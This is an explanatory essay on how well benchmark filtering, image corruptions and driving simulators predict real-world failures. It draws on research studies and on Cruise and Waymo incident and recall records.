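The retrained A makes slightly different mistakes from the original, so it gets 40 of the 200 questions right. B shares fewer of the original's mistakes and gets 80 right, although B and the retrained A are equally good overall. Even C scores higher than the retrained A. The test contains only questions that the original A got wrong, so it leaves out 80 of B's 200 mistakes but only 40 of the retrained A's 200. If the tester had used B to select the questions, B would have been at a disadvantage instead. The distortion shrinks as the models' mistakes become more alike, and it would disappear if B and the retrained A failed on the same questions.

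Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four datasets of questions about language and common sense. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, discards the test questions that enough of these classifiers answer correctly, and repeats. When they tested a model on questions filtered with the same pretrained model, it typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

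The rankings were also unstable among models that were not used for the filtering. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, scores clustered between 35% and 45%, with none higher. At that point, a few more right or wrong answers could change the ranking. Phang and colleagues point out that this instability is partly to be expected from a harder test, since models that are close to guessing will differ mainly by luck.

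Stronger filters also kept more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong label. A filter of this kind tends to keep wrongly labelled questions, because a model that gives the right answer appears to fail. Tests that people write specifically to fool a model show similar signs of bias. On two rounds of one such test, the targeted model scored well below chance while most others scored around chance, although Phang and colleagues had only two targeted models to examine. (Developers also use such questions for training, which raises different issues.)

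Scores on ImageNet-A, an image test, also depend on the model used to build it. The test consists of photographs that a model called ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A developer who looked only at ImageNet-A would see what appeared to be a large gain in robustness, though much of it came from surpassing ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy.

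### Newer models

Most of these results concern models trained only on ImageNet, which contains few blurred or noisy images. Many newer models are trained on images scraped from the web, where such images are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 vision models and found that scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. A high score on ImageNet-C may now reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

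Li and colleagues responded with six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures. Models' scores differed again, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants. But the benchmark is meant to measure how models handle unfamiliar input in general. The differences in scores don't establish that the models that did poorly will also fail on real photographs, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the new scores predict natural robustness better than the old ones.

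Research on CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions, helps explain why varied training data was the exception in 2020. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that CLIP kept most of its robustness when the training images most similar to the test sets were removed, so near-copies of the test images were not the main reason for it. Yet *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that when CLIP was trained only on natural images, with no artistic renditions, its performance on renditions dropped substantially. Web data seems to help largely because it contains the relevant kinds of image, so its benefits may not extend to kinds that are rare online. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also finds that large pretrained models do well on controlled datasets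 but are often less effective on real-world ones.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about images, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, under 133 image alterations of varying kind and strength. On a test of visual understanding, a severe change in brightness lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. Some resizing and warping operations lowered them by up to 34. How bad a picture looks to a person is thus a poor guide to how hard it is for these models. The study used only altered images, so its results don't show whether the models most sensitive to resizing also do worst on natural changes. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of models can change as a corruption gets stronger, which an average over all strengths hides.

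The closest recent counterpart to the earlier comparisons is *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), which uses street scenes. It tests models that label every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and compares their scores on artificially corrupted pictures with their scores on photographs taken in real snow, fog, rain and darkness.

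| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in on the whole, but this is too strong for fog or darkness. They also compared raw scores, so their high average has the same weakness as the correlations of Laugros and colleagues, because models that are better in general tend to do well on both artificial corruptions and natural changes.

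Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well even though the two look different to a person, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), an AI judge accepted only 3% to 19% of the snow and rain pictures made with simple rules, and such rules did best on fog. The two studies may not have used the same software, but together they suggest that how realistic a corruption looks can be a poor guide to how well it predicts real performance, as was the case for injected bugs.

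While these studies all try to predict which models will fail, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tried to predict which pictures a given model will fail on. For each of 44 classifiers, they took pictures that the model classified correctly, applied 18 artificial corruptions, and scored each picture by the average probability the model still gave to the right label. They then checked these scores against photographs of the same pictures on a screen or in print, taken under many conditions. These photographs are staged, but the changes in them come from real cameras and lighting.

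Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures with the worst scores accounted for 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. Choosing the pictures on which the model was initially least confident found 58% and 36%, and choosing at random would find about 20%. The scores were informative about individual pictures, since predictions fell most of the way to chance when Wei and colleagues swapped scores between pictures of the same category. A developer could therefore use artificial corruptions to decide which pictures are worth the expense of a physical test. For the most extreme print photographs, however, the scores were barely better than chance at separating the pictures that failed from those that did not.

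## Do failures found in driving simulators also happen with real vehicles?

Repeating a driving test on a track costs far more than photographing a picture again, so developers of driverless cars have even more reason to let a computer choose the tests. They often use a scenario search, a program that varies chosen details, or parameters, of a driving situation, like the crosswalk program described earlier. After each simulated run, the program scores how close the car came to breaking a safety rule, then tries new values, usually similar to those from the runs that came closest.

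*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a program that searches for failures by varying the shape of a road. The program measures how far the car strays from its lane, keeps the roads where it strays furthest, combines and alters them, and simulates the new roads. This kind of score doesn't distinguish a weakness in the driving software from a fault in the simulator, so the search can find either.

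### From the simulator to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated partway and walked on. The tests varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds).

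The intersection was at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The team drove around it collecting laser scans and photographs, and built a digital copy that included the bumps and cracks in the road. They required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so breaking this rule from the front means a collision or a near miss, though there is more room at the sides.

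Fremont and colleagues drew parameter values at random, and 2% of 1,294 simulated tests broke the rule. They chose seven tests for the track: two failures, three safe tests with parameter values close to those of failures, and two safe tests surrounded by other safe ones. They left out a group of failures with long starting delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. On the track, a pedestrian dummy was pulled across the road by a motor that someone started by hand when a countdown ended.

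| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, among other safe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator predicted that 15 runs would be safe, and 14 of them (93.3%) were. In the exception, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. Two more track runs of the same test gave 5.73 and 6.36 metres, so the simulated distance was typical of the real car's runs but did not show how close the car could get. This test had the second-safest simulated distance of the seven. Fremont and colleagues had classed it as marginal only because tests with similar parameters failed, which suggests that testers should consider the results of similar scenarios as well as a scenario's own score.

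Replays of the track data suggested why the car failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues give causes only for the track runs, so a failure that recurred on the track may have had a different cause in the simulator.

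The results show that the simulator was informative. If its results had been unrelated to what happened with the real vehicle, the chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight would be under 1%. But there were too few runs to tell how informative it was. A 95% confidence interval for the share of simulated failures that recur with the real vehicle runs from about 24% to 91%, and even this treats the eight runs as independent, although they came from only two tests. All the runs also involved the same intersection, kind of pedestrian behaviour and version of Apollo.

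### The same tests on a model car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could run many more tests because they used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) on both the physical car and a simulated copy. They trained one version of each network on simulated laps and another on physical laps. Every version drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

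The researchers then corrupted the camera images while the car was driving, using 19 kinds of corruption like those in ImageNet-C, each at five strengths. For each kind and strength, every network drove one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track, giving 285 pairs of laps. The table shows the number of laps on which the car left the track, even briefly.

| Corruption | Pairs of laps | Failures in simulation | Physical failures |
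|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Contrast, brightness and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Reduced resolution and distortion | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 |

The totals are close, but the simulated and physical results of individual tests often differed. Stocco and colleagues scored each failure by how early the car left the track and whether it returned. The scores matched in 58% of the pairs of laps, the physical lap was worse in 27%, and the simulated lap was worse in 15%. Some of these differences are small, since leaving the track one section later is enough to change the score. But the physical car also left the track for good more often, on 191 laps compared with 152 in simulation.

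Adversarial attacks, by contrast, did more harm in simulation than with the physical car. For each network, the researchers computed a faint pattern designed to push its steering to one side and added it to the camera images. The simulated lap was worse in 16 of 36 pairs, and the physical lap was never worse. Chauffeur failed on 8 of 12 simulated laps but on none of the physical ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and variation in real images weaken the attack. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore worry too much about these attacks and too little about blur and changes in lighting. However, the physical failures are still synthetic, because the team altered the real camera's images too.

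Simulation was also useful for choosing which physical tests to run, much as corruption scores were for choosing which pictures to photograph again. Stocco and colleagues had each network process the same image many times with random parts of the network switched off, and treated a wide spread in its steering as a sign of uncertainty. Of 86 tests that the networks passed in simulation, 25 failed physically. The 42 tests with above-median uncertainty in simulation included 21 of those 25 failures, while a random 42 would include about 12. But in all four failures that this selection missed, the car left the track and didn't return. The researchers also chose uncertainty after finding that the car's position on the track didn't help, so the method still needs to be tried on new tests.

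### False alarms

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can produce false alarms, failures that do not recur in reality, or create false confidence by missing real failures.

An earlier experiment measured both. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) had a small car drive around obstacles. They tested two driving programs. One steers directly from camera images, and the other locates obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, and plans a path around them. Unlike in the study by Stocco and colleagues, the simulated and real cars used the same trained version of each program. They also tried two intermediate set-ups in which a real car drove with either fully simulated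 sensor data or real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.

| Failed runs | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles added | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera program, obstacles at a turn | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar program, obstacles at a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

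The failure in the first row is a false alarm. The camera program still failed when a real car drove with simulated images, but it succeeded with real images. The simulated images therefore caused the failure, not the way the simulated car moved. The program had learned only from real images, so the simulated ones were probably too unfamiliar.

When a physical test is too expensive, developers can check whether a failure recurs in another simulator. Sorokin and colleagues give an example in which a car stays in its lane on a 70-metre road in one simulator but leaves the lane on the same road in two others. When they searched with one simulator at a time, an average of 47% of the failures recurred in the other simulators. When they searched with two at once and favoured roads on which both agreed, the average rose to 70%.

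Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with a real car, because simulators can share a mistake. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a digital copy of a small car better than either did alone, but the digital copy is itself a simulator. Discarding failures that only one simulator reproduces could also remove real ones, since that simulator may be the only one that models the weakness properly.

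The same test can even give different results when repeated in the same simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests gave inconsistent results when repeated, depending on how a failure was defined. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the scenarios they ran in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, could give inconsistent results. When Fremont and colleagues ran the same test five times in a deterministic simulator, the car took slightly different paths, so the variation came from the Apollo driving software or its connection to the simulator.

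A search is especially likely to pick up failures that don't repeat. Suppose that 1,000 scenarios each cause a failure in 5% of runs. A search that tries each one once will report about 50 failures, and about 47 of those scenarios will pass when rerun. These failures aren't necessarily false alarms, though, because a car that hits a pedestrian in 5% of runs is dangerous. Results also vary with real cars. When Fremont and colleagues ran one of their simulated failures four times on a track, the closest distance ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 metres. To find out whether a failure transfers, testers therefore need to compare how often it happens over repeated runs in both settings.

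Other false alarms are collisions that no driver could reasonably avoid, such as when a pedestrian walks into a stopped car. Simulators that replay recorded traffic produce many of these collisions, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared replayed traffic with traffic that brakes when something blocks its way, using four driving programs and 656 pairs of runs.

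| Runs that ended in a collision | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Tested car not at fault | 195 | 9 |

In almost all the collisions that were not the tested car's fault, a replayed vehicle hit it from behind. The increase in collisions that were its fault was small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Reactive traffic removes false alarms, but if the simulated drivers always brake in time, the simulator will also miss rear-end crashes that inattentive human drivers would cause.

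### Failures that the simulator misses

The lidar program passed all eight simulated runs but failed half of the real ones, twice by hitting an obstacle and twice by leaving the track. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the program the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs. Its failures therefore came from errors in locating obstacles, which did not appear in simulation because the simulator's sensor data was clean. The camera program failed every real run in an unfamiliar room but none of the simulated ones, probably because the simulated room did not reproduce the visual differences that caused the failures.

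The simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one with the same throttle, and its left turns had a radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8. But once the lidar program knew where the obstacles were, the two cars followed similar paths. Errors in sensing mattered more in this experiment than errors in movement, though this might not hold for a full-sized car braking on a wet road. Stocco and colleagues list other factors their simulator left out, including friction, battery voltage, and the delay between a steering command and the car's response. They did not vary these one at a time, so it is unclear how many of the extra physical failures each one caused.

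Some safety assessments also leave out sensing errors. According to the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, allows idealised perception in parts of its virtual testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider the procedure, which also includes physical checks, suitable for a limited assessment. But passing such a simulation is little evidence of how well a car detects obstacles. In the small-car experiment, idealised perception would have hidden every failure of the lidar program.

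Failures that a simulator misses are harder to discover than false alarms. Testing a simulated failure on a track will expose a false alarm, but a search can't find a failure that its simulator can't produce. Fremont and colleagues found their near miss at 1.94 metres only because they used 15 of their 23 track runs for tests that they expected the car to pass. In the experiments with small cars, simulated passes were even less reliable. Stocco and colleagues' networks passed 86 tests in simulation but failed 29% of them physically. The programs of Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco failed 7 of 24 real runs in settings where the programs had passed every simulated run. These failure rates depend heavily on how difficult the tests were and don't apply to ordinary driving.

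Few researchers measure either error directly. The 2026 survey covers 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or how well a system recognised objects, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. As with artificial fog, realistic images do not guarantee that a simulator predicts failures well. The survey recommends datasets of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail, with separate results for routine and borderline scenarios.

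### Simulators built from real recordings

Newer simulators try to make sensor data more realistic by reconstructing streets from recordings of real drives. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns such recordings into scenarios for CARLA. A camera-based driving program behaved more like it had on the real drive when it used the reconstructed images than when it used CARLA's own, but the test covered only one urban scenario. More realistic images should help with failures like those of the camera program above.

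The reconstruction is most accurate along the path of the car that made the recording, and it gets worse as the tested car moves away from that path. A car that is about to crash has often left the recorded path, so *AETHER* marks each moment of a run as trusted or untrusted. For two of the four driving programs, UniAD and VAD, Li and colleagues measured how well the program's own object detector worked at increasing distances from the recorded path. They trusted the images as long as the detector kept at least 90% of its accuracy, which gave limits of 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD. They used UniAD's limit for the other two programs without checking it on them.

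With reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened at trusted moments. For the rest, Li and colleagues could not tell whether the driving program or the images caused the collision. Setting doubtful collisions aside is useful, but the images at trusted moments can still be unrealistic, because the 90% limit compares the detector with its own performance on reconstructed images along the recorded path. UniAD's detection score was already lower on those images (0.265) than on real ones (0.380). Its driving score also fell by half when it started 3 metres from the recorded path, even though its detector did almost as well there as on the path.

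Learned world models are neural networks that generate what the car's sensors would record next, and some can respond to how the car drives. Waymo has announced one that generates data for several kinds of sensor. The 2026 survey warns that a learned simulator can match recorded drives and still be wrong once the car does something the recorded car did not. It recommends checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time, and agreement between sensors, using data that neither the simulator nor the driving program learned from. These checks matter most when a search for collisions chooses the scenarios, because it will steer the simulator toward events that are rare in recordings of ordinary driving.

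## Do driving tests anticipate the failures seen on public roads?

Fremont and colleagues found that simulated failures can recur with a real car on a test track. Such a failure may still involve a situation that never comes up in traffic, a doubt that *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) raises about generated scenarios in general. Cars on public roads may also fail in situations that nobody thought to test. Checking for either problem requires a record of how deployed cars have failed, and the public record has large gaps.

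### What the records leave out

A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars to NHTSA. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one of these reports, from June 2026. A Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a fast-moving SUV crossed two lanes and hit it from behind. Waymo had to report the crash because an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital. The reports therefore include a crash that the stationary car could hardly have avoided, but omit failures that don't lead to a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

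California collects reports of its own, and recalls and investigations add detail on a small number of events.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Crashes that meet set criteria | Failures without a crash; some details, such as the exact place |
| California collision reports | Collisions in the state, including minor ones | Failures without a collision |
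| California disengagement reports | Moments in road testing when the automation failed or a test driver took over for safety | Commercial service with no driver on board; errors that the test driver missed |
| Recall reports | Defects that a company treats as a safety risk, with a chronology | Usually, any tests that came before the failure |
| Investigation reports | A close reconstruction of a few events | Events that investigators did not select |

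### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, for which the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the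 pedestrian had fallen out of view of the lidar object detector, and that Exponent thought the car could not have predicted the accident.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman disagrees about the first impact. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he argues that the car had several ways to avoid it, but was not programmed to recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit someone. If he is right, a fairly simple test with a pedestrian in danger one lane over could have exposed part of the problem. On Exponent's account, the failure began only after the car stopped, so a test would have needed to reproduce the whole unlikely sequence.

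It is unclear whether Cruise had ever simulated a collision that left a person lying under the car. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that pulling over after a crash is a safety feature. In a test of minor side collisions that required the car to clear the road, the same behaviour would have counted as a success.

Cruise halted its driverless service, recalled the collision-detection software in 950 cars and updated it. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports the company's estimate that, without the update, a similar collision could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have to drive roughly 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA, and would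 have needed 15 to 150 weeks to drive that far. Simulation can produce such a collision in minutes, but only if someone thinks to include it or a search can find it.

### Stopped school buses

Stopped school buses are common and an obvious thing to test, but Waymo's cars began driving past them in the autumn of 2025. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA. Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, but the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

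The failure came from the combination of parts, so each part could have passed its own test. Waymo wrote that it validated the eventual fix, but it described no school-bus tests of the August release. Either it ran no such tests, or the tests lacked whatever caused the software to classify the car as blocking the bus.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus violation on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October after the rate of violations rose, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. These totals may differ from Waymo's partly because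 a violation does not always lead to a citation and the recall covers only one cause.

On January 12, 2026, after the fix, a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus for a different reason. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

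On video, this failure looks much like the autumn failures, but the fix for those would not have prevented it. A simulation that assumes remote assistants always answer correctly would not have reproduced it either. A test catalogue with a single entry for "passes a stopped school bus" would therefore combine at least two types of failure.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The period after the update was probably much longer than the period before it, so the incident rate may still have fallen. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the ten months after, 60% would have come later even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3. The real rates are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After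 the* (2026) notes that the total is marked as confidential in the regulator's filing, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

### A city without traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that this approach had worked in smaller outages, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had therefore already had a fair test, in real traffic, of how a single car handles a dark light.

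The trouble came from the number of cars sending requests at once. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first lights failed. Cars waited at intersections for responses, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A small increase in demand can cause such a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. Most cars would wait only briefly at 130 requests a minute, but at 150 the backlog would grow by ten a minute. After an hour, a newly stopped car would have 600 others ahead of it and would wait more than four minutes. A simulation of one car at one intersection would not reveal this backlog, however realistic its sensors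 and traffic.

The outage also shows how incomplete the public record can be. Waymo disclosed that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Not all of these stops involved dark traffic lights, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The city had far fewer cases on file. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers its figures too low because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. One of the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

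An emergency on June 8, 2025 had given a partial warning. According to SFMTA, the city's dispatchers then called Waymo's first-responder hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. That hotline is separate from the service that handles the cars' requests for help, but the incident suggested that Waymo's staff might struggle with a surge in requests. The city now wants regulators to require companies to hold disaster drills with local agencies.

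Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also notify its cars of a regional outage so that they don't have to request help at each light, its product director said at a hearing covered by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. After the Cruise crash, Koopman suggested that a car that hits a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before moving again. That rule is sensible for a rare event in one place, but a similar precaution at every dark light overloaded Waymo's staff.

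### Floods and construction zones

Waymo recalled its software twice more in the spring of 2026. On April 20, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when those roads were likely to flood.

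The other recall covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had not released a permanent fix when it filed the report in June.

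Roadworks are about as foreseeable as school buses, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance. But the particular layout of signs and cones, or the competing hazard, that triggers the error may be hard to anticipate. Every car with the same software may make the same mistake when it encounters that layout or hazard. Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, so they may represent only a few distinct situations. Comparisons of proportions should therefore count situations as well as incidents.

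In the small-car experiments described earlier, errors in locating obstacles caused many of the failures that the simulator missed. By contrast, in the flooded-road and autumn school-bus cases, the cars detected the hazard but then made the wrong decision about it. A simulator with perfect sensor data could in principle have exposed both, if it had included the right situation and a rule that counted driving on as a failure.

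### Comparing generated crashes with recorded ones

A direct comparison would sort generated and recorded failures into the same types and compare the share of each type. The shares among generated failures depend on the simulator's settings. In the *AETHER* experiment, for instance, collisions that were not the tested car's fault nearly disappeared once the surrounding traffic could react. Crash reports combined with mileage could help set a realistic rate for such collisions, which include rear-end impacts like the one in Scottsdale.

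The road cases also had different triggers from the searches described earlier, which mostly vary the shape of the road, the movements of other road users or the errors in the sensors. Of the cases above, only the Cruise crash began with another road user's sudden movement. The others involved a stop arm, dark traffic lights, closure signs, cones, flood water and a wrong answer from a person in Michigan. These are a few prominent cases rather than a representative sample, and a full set of crash reports would contain many more ordinary collisions. But they suggest that a search over pedestrian speeds and sensor noise covers only part of what goes wrong.

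Some researchers rebuild recorded crashes instead of inventing scenarios. *TRACE* (2026) takes NHTSA crash reports, retrieves the real road layout from map data and uses a language model to infer how the vehicles moved. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) also starts from documented failures. *SoVAR* (2024) puts the automated car in the place of each road user in turn while the others follow their reconstructed paths. It ignores collisions in which the tested car was almost stationary, to exclude crashes like the one in Scottsdale. Leaving these out is reasonable when testing for collisions, but standing still was itself the failure in the San Francisco power cut.

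These methods show that a crash of that kind is possible, but most crash reports concern human drivers. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), by Waymo's own researchers, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

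This is good evidence that the software avoids many errors that kill people. It is much weaker evidence about the software's own errors, for the same reason that a test made from one model's mistakes favours other models. In every case in the set, human driving ended in a death. An automated car does not drink or look at a phone, so it will avoid many of these deaths. The set leaves out situations that people usually handle without trouble, and an automated car may fail in some of those. For example, few human drivers would stop for a school bus and then drive on because they thought they were holding it up, or wait at a dark traffic light for someone else's permission.

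*Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) aims to reproduce rear-end crashes of every severity. Even if the generated crashes matched the recorded mix perfectly, they would still represent only the crashes that human drivers have.

### Failures that testing prevented

A developer could reply that road incidents are an unfair sample for judging tests. If a test exposes a weakness and engineers fix it before release, the weakness never causes an incident. The failures that remain will be the ones the tests missed, so even good tests will seem to predict road failures poorly.

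The reply is correct as far as it goes. Suppose that two companies release cars with the following weaknesses.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses its tests can reproduce | 180 | 9 |
| Weaknesses its tests cannot reproduce | 20 | 20 |
| Found and fixed before release | 171 | 0 |
| Remaining on the road | 29 | 29 |

Companies A and B each have 29 remaining weaknesses, 20 of which their tests could never have found. Testing removed 86% of Company A's original weaknesses and none of Company B's. Even so, their road records will look alike if the remaining weaknesses cause equally many incidents. A list of incidents can therefore show that tests missed something, but not what share of real failures they anticipated.

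The reply is weaker for failures that recur after a company knows about them. By January 2026, Waymo had studied the school-bus problem and validated a fix. Its cars also entered construction lanes in the Bay Area after it had already responded to the Phoenix closures. The later events may have had new causes, as the one involving the remote assistant's error did. But Waymo already knew about these general situations, and its testing had not covered enough of the ways they could go wrong.

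Distinguishing Company A from Company B would require a dated log of the weaknesses each company found and fixed before release. Because some of those weaknesses might never have mattered in traffic, each company could also run the old, unrepaired versions of its software in simulation on a random sample of ordinary driving situations. If the old versions often failed, the tests had prevented real incidents, but if they almost never failed, the tests had mostly found failures that do not occur in traffic. Measuring the rarest failures would require a very large sample or a separate estimate of how often their triggers arise.

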